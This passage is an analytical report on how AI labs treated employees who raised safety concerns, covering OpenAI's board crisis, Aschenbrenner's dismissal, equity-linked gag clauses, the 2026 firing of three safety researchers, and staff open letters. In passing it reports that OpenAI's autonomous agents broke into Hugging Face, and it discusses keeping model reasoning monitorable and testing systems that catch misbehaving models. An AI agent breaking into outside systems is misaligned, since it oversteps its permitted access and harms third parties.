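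Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports her sworn statement that Altman lied to her when he said the legal department thought a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, which reviewed launches internally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* also reports her complaint that he told different people opposite things. A deployment of GPT-4 in India had also worried the directors, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

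The board removed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (quoted in Futurism, 2026). Most of the staff then signed a letter demanding his return, as did Sutskever, who later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman came back within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. A board investigation later exonerated Altman, who became a director again in March 2024, according to Woo and Palazzolo. Sutskever resigned two months later, and Murati has also left. OpenAI dismissed neither. At the trial, Altman denied claims that he was dishonest.

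Sutskever, a co-founder with a seat on the board, felt that he had to send his complaint by disappearing email, so an ordinary researcher probably had little reason to trust a formal channel at the time. But the secrecy also made his claims harder to check. He wrote about Altman's alleged misstatement of the legal team's view without asking Jason Kwon, the executive whose view it was, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Asking Kwon might have alerted Altman, though Sutskever admitted that in another instance it hadn't occurred to him to verify what Murati told him. He has since concluded that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

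The allegation about the safety review looks stronger now than it did in the memo, because Murati has made it herself under oath. If she had made it openly in 2023, she might have strengthened the board's case, but at greater risk to herself.

Directors can also be poorly placed to receive complaints. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Toner, one of the few people who could act on a complaint about the chief executive, was therefore already at risk of losing her seat.

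### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or research secrets. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly found it helpful, and that after a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

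The incident gives his concern some independent support. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from an employee forum, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Executives told staff about it in April but didn't tell the public or the FBI. They took the intruder for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government.

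Aschenbrenner says that the board pressed executives about security, that the executives were very unhappy with him, and that HR gave him an official warning for sending the memo to directors. He also says an HR officer called his concern about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, the same month it opened its own reporting line.

OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking. He says the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what in it was confidential, he says, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–28. He considered this harmless because OpenAI had already publicly announced a four-year plan. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation,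 because he hadn't at first remembered whom he had sent the document to.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's June 2024 article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, a spokesperson told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns the employee had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation".

Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI told him the opposite in private. By his account, the company said it was firing him over the leak, instead of warning him, because he already had a warning for the memo. Both statements could be technically true, since a company that dismisses people on their second offence can sincerely give that offence as the reason. But if the first offence was telling directors about a security problem, the employee has still lost his job partly for telling them.

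He is the only public source for most of his account, and he concedes that he was probably annoying about security and not always diplomatic. He also had other disagreements with the leadership. He had declined to sign the staff letter of November 2023, and he says a company lawyer asked him about his views on AI and whether his team was loyal. But OpenAI had promoted him a few months before it fired him, so poor work is an unlikely explanation.

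### Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo resign

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, immediately after Sutskever announced his own departure, according to Fortune (2024). He had taken his objections directly to OpenAI's leaders. In posts quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with them about priorities for some time "until we reached a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

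OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team. The promise helped the company recruit researchers and seems to have mattered a great deal to the team. Aschenbrenner says the company decided not to keep it. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled for computing power, and Altman publicly agreed with him that OpenAI had much more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work.

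Kokotajlo had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He told the New York Times that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little changed. Saunders (2024), another former OpenAI researcher, later gave the US Senate a similar reason for resigning.

The reasons for these resignations are clearer than those for the dismissals because the resignations involve no disputed breach of rules. Leike had about as much access to the leadership as an employee can have, and by his own account he used it for a long time. The leaders heard him and chose differently. An anonymous channel or a promise not to retaliate would not have changed that, though a board willing to enforce the commitment on computing power might have.

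### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

Kokotajlo's resignation also helped to expose an exit agreement that few people outside OpenAI knew about. Like many start-ups, OpenAI pays staff partly in equity, which they earn gradually, or "vest", as they work. Employees normally expect to keep vested equity when they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI could cancel a departing employee's vested equity if they refused to sign the agreement.

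That agreement contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and barred people from revealing that they had made the promise. Because OpenAI was private, former staff also depended on it to let them sell their equity, and Vox found that OpenAI had reserved the power to exclude them from sales.

Employees who had said nothing bad about anyone could therefore lose several years' pay by declining to sign. Kokotajlo refused, although he had about $1.7 million at stake, most of what his family owned. Aschenbrenner also refused. OpenAI had dismissed him just before his first equity was due to vest, then offered him nearly $1 million of it if he signed. He thought such a condition might be more defensible for severance pay, which people haven't yet earned, than for equity they already own.

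After the first Vox article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing the company to do so and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained such provisions. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but executives had at least approved the power to cancel equity.

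Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless it had also promised not to criticise them. They still had to keep its confidential information secret.

The threat may have worked even though OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with $1 million of vested equity who thought there was a 10% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $100,000 for speaking out and probably nothing for staying quiet. The agreements also affected current employees, who heard less from former colleagues about their reasons for leaving and so had less information when deciding whether to raise a similar concern.

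### The four demands of June 2024

Kokotajlo and 12 other signers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* a few weeks later. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment.

| What the signers asked companies to do | What has changed by December 2026 | What is still missing |
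|---|---|---|
| Stop using contracts or vested equity to prevent criticism about risks | OpenAI withdrew its exit terms. In October 2024 Anthropic promised that non-disparagement clauses would not cover safety concerns | Meta still enforced a non-disparagement agreement in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports. California requires large developers to have an anonymous channel and to share reports with directors. The EU's AI Office takes anonymous reports | No lab appears to have authorised an independent body to receive them, and former staff have weaker protection |
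| Support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets | OpenAI promises not to punish good-faith reports to regulators or Congress | No comparable promise for criticism in public |
| Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | EU law protects some people who do this | California's AI law does not cover the press, and OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure as misconduct |

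Companies have made the most progress on the first demand. OpenAI acted on it because journalists had already exposed the agreements. Much of the progress on the second demand came from legislation. OpenAI had opposed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which also contained whistleblower protections. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he was disappointed but not surprised by the company's opposition.

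Companies were least likely to accept the fourth demand, because it would let an employee decide that internal routes had failed and then publish secrets. The signers tried to narrow it by accepting that, once a company had an adequate anonymous process, people should use that first. A reporting line that ends with the company's own compliance staff falls well short of the process they described, though a lab with any reporting line could now argue that it has met the condition.

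The third demand is the hardest to check, since a company can support open criticism in a policy while its managers make critics miserable.

### The executive who opposed an adult mode

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, spoke out against a planned ChatGPT adult mode allowing sexual content, which Altman announced in October 2025. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

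A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and OpenAI gave that as the reason for dismissing her. She denies discriminating against anyone. According to TechSpot, OpenAI says the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Her opposition to adult mode and the discrimination complaint both appear to be real. Almost nothing about the complaint is public, including what she allegedly did, who investigated it and what they found. It is also unclear whether she raised her objections through a formal channel or only in ordinary discussion. Suspicion of retaliation is based mostly on the timing, and anyone who accepts OpenAI's explanation has to take the company's word for it.

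### Cause and pretext

Google and OpenAI accused Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister of breaking rules. Each accusation could be the real reason for the dismissal or a pretext. It could also be both in a sense, if the person did break a rule but the company would have overlooked it in someone less troublesome. Proving a breach therefore doesn't settle whether the company retaliated. That depends on whether it would have dismissed a colleague who had done the same thing but never objected. Californian courts apply much the same test when an employee sues under the state's AI law.

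| Case | Time between objection and exit | How the company treated similar conduct | Reasons in writing | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | One day after her two emails | Colleagues' figures on late paper reviews; nothing on similar emails | Kacholia's email | By Google, which then changed some procedures |
| Mitchell | About 11 weeks after she began to criticise Gebru's exit | Nothing public | A short public statement | By Google's investigators and a review committee |
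| Aschenbrenner | About a year after the memo reached directors | He says that sharing such documents was normal | Nothing public | None known |
| Beiermeister | About three months after the announcement of adult mode | Nothing public | Nothing public | None known |

The timing of a dismissal is the easiest evidence of retaliation to get and also the easiest to misread. A dismissal the day after a complaint looks retaliatory, but a company that wanted to hide its motive could wait. When someone objects often, almost anything that happens to them will come soon after an objection, whether or not the two are related.

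The treatment of similar breaches is much better evidence. Suppose that 20 people at an imaginary lab shared internal documents with outsiders without permission last year, and that two of them had earlier complained about a safety test. The lab dismissed four of the 20, including both complainers. If it had picked four people at random, the chance of picking both would have been:

4/20 × 3/19 = about 3%

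That would be a good reason to suspect retaliation, unless the two complainers had shared something more sensitive. In Aschenbrenner's case, OpenAI at the same time dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. If Izmailov had never challenged the leadership, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI was simply strict about leaks. But he had also spent time on the safety team, and The Information could not establish what either man had leaked.

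Comparisons can also mislead if the company looks for breaches only among its critics. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI found the document by going through everything he had done on its systems. If a third of employees have shared something they shouldn't have, thorough searches of critics will turn up a breach about a third of the time. The company could then truthfully say that everyone it dismissed had broken the rules, while equally careless colleagues kept their jobs because nobody had searched their files. A reviewer should ask why the company searched as well as what it found.

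Written reasons for a dismissal help if the company gives them at the time, because it can't easily change its explanation later. A dismissal letter to Aschenbrenner that mentioned the earlier warning would largely settle his dispute with OpenAI. Companies have legal reasons to write as little as possible, so an internal policy would have to require such a letter.

An independent reviewer could see the personnel file, the messages between managers and the record of similar cases, which outsiders can't see. Neither of Google's reviews was independent, since Google conducted both. A lab could let a board committee hire the reviewer, and could commit in advance to publishing the conclusion. Companies often say they can't discuss a dismissal because of the employee's privacy, but the employee can waive that privacy, and usually has good reason to if they believe the stated grounds were a pretext.

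The details of Beiermeister's case would be harder to make public, because the man who accused her also has privacy interests. Judging by her rank, he too had raised a concern about someone more senior, and the company owed him protection from retaliation as well. A rule that made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone who had opposed a launch would protect safety staff at the expense of people who report them for misconduct. A reviewer would have to examine his complaint on its merits before asking whether OpenAI used it as an excuse to dismiss her.

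## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in autumn 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers together. As in the earlier cases, outsiders can't see the evidence. Unlike the earlier dissenters, two of the three had jobs that required them to share information with people outside the company.

### From the Hugging Face investigation to the letter

In July, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour. Jasmine Wang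 co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She had also coined "pacing", the term later used in the Pacing the Frontier letter.

On 12 September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published principles for outside assessors, which included time for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors disclosed them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

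The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers deny telling the press about their dismissals.

In a memo to staff on 7 October, a research leader whom OpenAI hasn't named said the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to NPR, which received a copy from OpenAI. The researchers published those recommendations the next day in a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and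 keep its promise to host outside auditors.

OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that the company alleged a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI also praised their willingness to challenge ideas.

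### Three people, three different reasons

OpenAI has given the public one general reason for all three dismissals. The researchers each report hearing something more specific.

| | OpenAI's public reason | What the person reports hearing from OpenAI | The person's reply | Reasons in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Violations of policy on sensitive information | The problem was how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape | None, by his account |
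| Balesni | The same | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed | None public; he invited OpenAI to write to him with any specific concerns |
| Wang | The same | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes | None public |

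OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator. If so, the explanations in the table are incomplete. Wang's account, for example, covers one email, and an employee who had opened several would be in a very different position. But OpenAI hasn't described any of the other violations, so people outside the company can't assess them.

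The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for "raising safety concerns or speaking out", while Korbak and Balesni report that the company objected to their contact with outsiders. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for something he told METR and still believe that it had not punished him for raising a concern. When Forlini asked about the dismissals, the company described a pattern of misconduct and didn't link it to METR. But it told NPR that the problem went "beyond" work with an evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the problem.

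The letter doesn't identify a specific safety warning that led to the dismissals either. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, but that is a claim about motive. The case therefore differs from that of Aschenbrenner, who says the company gave him a formal warning for sending a memo to directors.

Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a new model design that might be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never put that allegation to them.

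### Guessing where the line is

The letter's main argument is that if people can now be suddenly dismissed for conduct that was normal last month, everyone left at OpenAI must guess what is allowed. This assumes that the conduct was normal and that it was the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI disputes at least the first assumption.

The argument doesn't fit Wang's case very well, because reading an executive's email was presumably never normal, and her defence is that it was an accident. It fits Korbak's and Balesni's cases better. Korbak and colleagues describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time", while OpenAI calls the policies clear.

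Both descriptions could be accurate. A company can have a clear written ban on sharing internal information without approval and still let people answer evaluators' questions informally for months because everybody is in a hurry. It is entitled to start enforcing the rule, but if it dismisses people without first warning them, their colleagues learn that habits they picked up from their managers can get them fired.

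Suppose instead that OpenAI is right about everything, and that each of the three broke a clear rule in a serious way. Colleagues could still become afraid, because they don't know what the three did. Consider a researcher at an imaginary lab who deals with an outside evaluator. She could do any of the following, starting with the safest:

1. Send a document that the legal team has approved.
2. Answer a factual question on a call, such as which version of a model the team tested.
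3. Mention a log that the evaluator hasn't thought to request.
4. Share a draft analysis after deleting the sensitive details.
5. Hand over the design of an unreleased model.

If the lab forbids only the fifth and everybody knows it, the other four continue. But if the lab dismisses someone for the fifth and tells staff only that he mishandled information, colleagues who know he talked to the evaluator a lot can't tell whether he lost his job over the second item on the list or the fifth. A cautious person will stick to approved documents. The lab then loses three useful practices it never meant to ban, even though the dismissal was fair. Losing the third would damage an investigation most, because an evaluator can't request a log without knowing it exists.

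Even a little doubt can produce this effect. If the researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab secretly objects to informal answers, and a 20% chance that it would dismiss her if so, she sees a 2% risk of losing her job for an answer that doesn't benefit her. She might answer anyway because she cares about the investigation, but the lab is then relying on her conscience to overcome doubt that its own ambiguity created.

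The way the researchers were dismissed could add to the fear. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Many safety researchers would naturally take a serious concern to the head of safety, but those who think that executive dismissed Korbak unfairly may keep quiet or go elsewhere. Wang said that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

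It is unclear how many colleagues reacted this way. Forlini describes a debate inside OpenAI, and the researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. But the researchers had already left, so they probably heard this from friends, who would be among those most upset by the dismissals. Employees who thought the company had acted properly had less reason to contact them.

### Why OpenAI might need strict rules

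OpenAI defended its decision by saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust", Chan reported. Outside investigations also depend on trust, because some employees must be able to see very sensitive records and decide what to pass on. Executives who don't trust those employees will give outsiders less access, so careless contact with outsiders can harm independent evaluation as well as the company.

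METR also reviews Anthropic's safety work, and OpenAI can't be expected to rely only on METR's staff to keep the two companies' secrets apart, however scrupulous they may be. Balesni's project carried a similar risk, because negotiating commitments about model designs across several companies requires discussing model designs. He says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, but an executive could reasonably reply that it wasn't up to him to decide which details were sensitive. Aschenbrenner had also edited a document before sending it to outsiders, and OpenAI still treated it as a leak.

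Good motives can't be a complete defence, because the employees most convinced that sharing information will make AI safer are also the most likely to share too much. If sincerity excused every breach, the rule would not restrain the people most inclined to break it.

All of this justifies having a rule and enforcing it, but it doesn't justify failing to tell staff what the rule forbids. A rule deters the wrong conduct if people can't tell what it covers. OpenAI could explain which kinds of sharing it considered a breach without revealing any secret the three had allegedly mishandled. The employees' privacy is a weak reason not to, since the three have already described the accusations in public, and it is no reason to withhold written explanations from the three themselves.

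OpenAI's reporting policy doesn't resolve the problem. It treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, but METR is a third party that OpenAI invited in. Whether a particular answer to METR was authorised depends on what Korbak's managers had told him to do, and perhaps on unrecorded conversations.

### Outside evaluators since the dismissals

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended that work. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first group of "embedded" assessors.

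*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI intends to conduct two assessments with METR. In one, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see saved versions of the model and monitoring records. In the other, METR will test the systems meant to catch misbehaving models. This access is substantial and counts against the more pessimistic half of the researchers' prediction.

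The other half is harder to judge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Korbak called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. The AI commentator Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but agreed that it fell short of the pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

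The new programme is narrower than what Altman promised, but not necessarily narrower than what METR had during the summer. No public evidence connects the restrictions to the dismissals. OpenAI might have imposed them anyway once its lawyers had worked out what "employee-like" would mean in practice.

The arrangements meet part of the letter's request for clear rules. Apollo, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, can talk to employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. An approved employee now has much better protection than Korbak seems to have had, because she can point to the list.

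For everyone else, the clearer rule is also stricter. Suppose Ana, who found the outdated bioweapons test, worked at a lab with the same rules and was not on the list. If she told an assessor that the launch documents contained the wrong result, the assessor would have to involve the company before discussing it properly, so she could hardly use the assessor to bypass a manager she feared.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a sensible precaution against spreading rumors. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives the company a reason not to refuse lightly. But an employee whose remark led to such a disclosure might worry about being identified, especially if only a few people had spoken to the assessors.

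### Records that could settle the dispute

Nearly all the useful evidence is in private hands, though not all of it is in OpenAI's.

| Record | Who should have it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on sharing information with evaluators, with the date of each change | OpenAI | Whether the policies were clear when Korbak and Balesni acted |
| Korbak's messages to METR | OpenAI and METR | Whether he disclosed anything the investigation didn't need |
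| Balesni's exchanges with managers, executives and directors | OpenAI | Whether they knew what he was sharing and approved it |
| Wang's requests to IT and the email system's logs | OpenAI | Whether she asked to lose access first, how many messages she opened and how soon she reported it |
| The investigation's instructions and findings | OpenAI | What prompted it, whose records it covered and how OpenAI treated others who had done the same things |

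Wang's account would be the easiest to check, since a handful of timestamps could confirm or refute most of it, while checking Korbak's would take more judgement. METR could compare OpenAI's version with its own copies of the messages, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, and taking sides against a company whose models it is about to assess would be awkward.

The investigation's findings matter most for judging whether the dismissals were retaliatory. OpenAI says that one investigation led to all three dismissals, but the researchers report three quite different accusations. Perhaps the company was looking for the source of a leak, searched the records of everyone who might have been responsible, and found several unrelated breaches. Or it may have searched only the records of people it already considered troublesome. The investigators' instructions would help to establish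 which of these happened.

A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce such records, but the researchers might struggle to bring one under California's AI law, which doesn't cover warnings to an evaluator such as METR. They would probably need to cite an internal warning instead. Balesni's discussions with directors and executives about monitorability might qualify, depending on what he told them.

To learn how safe the three researchers' former colleagues feel, someone independent would have to ask staff whether they have put off raising a concern or answering an evaluator since October, and why. Even the full file on all three would not show this. If many staff had held back and the file showed that the dismissals were fair, OpenAI could repair much of the damage by explaining its rules. Clearer rules would do little good if the file showed that the accusations were a pretext, because staff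 would have learned that following the rules did not protect them.

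## Open letters and a public resignation in 2026, and how leaders responded

OpenAI had already dismissed the three researchers when they published their letter. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of current employees of AI companies had twice signed public letters alongside employees of rival companies. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both it and his previous employer of recklessness. Senior leaders agreed with a surprising amount of this criticism, which makes it harder to tell how safe it was to voice.

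### Why employees sign together

An open letter from current staff falls between raising a concern internally and external whistleblowing. The signers often address their own executives and intend to keep their jobs, but anyone can read the letter. Because signers usually state opinions rather than secrets, the company can't easily accuse them of leaking. They have little legal protection, since American labour law seldom covers objections to a product and California's AI law doesn't cover statements to the public.

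The signers' main protection is their number. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss five people over a letter and picks them at random from those who signed. Each signer faces a 50% risk if ten people sign, but less than 1% if 600 do. A real company would probably target the organisers or people it already found difficult, so the risk wouldn't fall evenly. The first signers also have to commit before they know whether anyone will follow.

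One more signature on a long list hardly changes a company's decision, so people presumably sign partly to be counted. A letter also has to be general enough for hundreds of people to agree on. Ana couldn't use one to get the outdated bioweapons test rerun, because she would have to publish a confidential result that few of the signers could judge.

If Google alone turns down a contract, OpenAI may take it, so Google's executives can argue that refusing would achieve nothing. Employees of both companies can answer that argument by signing a joint letter that asks both to refuse.

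### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Employees of those two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes them asking their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight.

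The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signers at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. By 28 February, there were 573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). OpenAI is a far smaller company, so its signers were almost certainly a larger share of its staff. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March.

About three-quarters of those 900 therefore signed after the first reports. Some may have learned of the letter only from the news, but the pattern also fits Asch's finding that disagreeing is much easier once somebody else has done it. The organisers checked that signers were current employees and let them withhold their names from the public. Signing this way was confidential rather than anonymous, so signers had to trust whoever kept the list.

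The most senior supporter was Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reports that he personally endorsed the letter. The Decoder reports only that Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position when more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to him separately, asking that Google adopt the same limits. Either way, an employee who signed could point to a very senior colleague with similar views.

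OpenAI nevertheless made a deal with the Pentagon. Two OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the deal, WrittenlyHub reports, and employees of rival companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its legal fight over military use. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", according to Fortune.

In April, more than 560 Google employees wrote to Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to refuse all classified military work. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that the signers included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers from Google DeepMind. The employees argued that on classified projects their technology could contribute to surveillance or lethal weapons without their finding out. Fortune (2026) reported that by early May Google had followed OpenAI and xAI in agreeing to let the military use its models.

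The signers of the February letter had objected to two uses, and a military contract that effectively ruled out both would have satisfied them. Amodei evidently doubted that OpenAI's contract did so. The outcome of the April letter is easier to judge, because its signers wanted no classified work at all and Google went ahead with a military deal. That letter had about a seventh as many signatures as the 2018 protest against Project Maven.

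### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. Its signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They worried that AI companies might soon automate AI research itself, with unpredictable effects on the speed of progress.

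SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers of the open letter on its first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines. Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day, and welcomed the breadth of support as evidence in itself.

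It is good evidence that many people inside the labs want governments to be able to slow AI down, but it doesn't show much about whether they can safely disagree with their employers.

When a chief executive signs an open letter, the number of employees who also sign doesn't show whether they feel safe disagreeing with leaders. At a lab where people say what they think, 30% might sign. The same share might sign at a lab where people repeat only what leaders already approve of, because the chief executive has made it safe. If the chief executive opposed the letter, perhaps 20% would still sign at the first lab but only 1% at the second, and outsiders would learn much more from the count. A chief executive's signature may even make employees uncomfortable about not signing.

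The request also required little of the companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a call for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", so an executive could sign it and approve a launch days later without contradiction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

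A letter like this can still help people with more specific disagreements. Someone who suggests delaying a model can now cite the chief executive's signature, and colleagues will find it harder to treat the suggestion as disloyal. But agreeing that the industry should be able to slow down doesn't commit anyone to delaying that model.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a series of posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge amount of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself.

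Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first equity would have vested. He therefore had less to gain from the company's success than most people who resign over safety, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He also told her he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

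He described no internal complaint in that interview, so it is unclear what he had first raised inside the company. It is also hard to see which channel would have suited a complaint, because Anthropic's published reporting policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and he was objecting to the company's basic strategy. By his own account, people at Anthropic understood the danger and carried on because they believed "no one else will act responsibly", so a manager could have listened patiently to his objection and still had nothing to fix.

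Three of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic agreed with him, which was more unusual than his resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Anthropic's official statement praised the company's safeguards.

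Hubinger's reply is better evidence of open debate at Anthropic than the signatures on the July letter, because he publicly admitted something embarrassing about work he was responsible for. It doesn't show that a junior engineer could do the same, because seniority protects people and Amodei had been warning about similar risks for years.

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in social media posts, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). The next day Amodei told CNN, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

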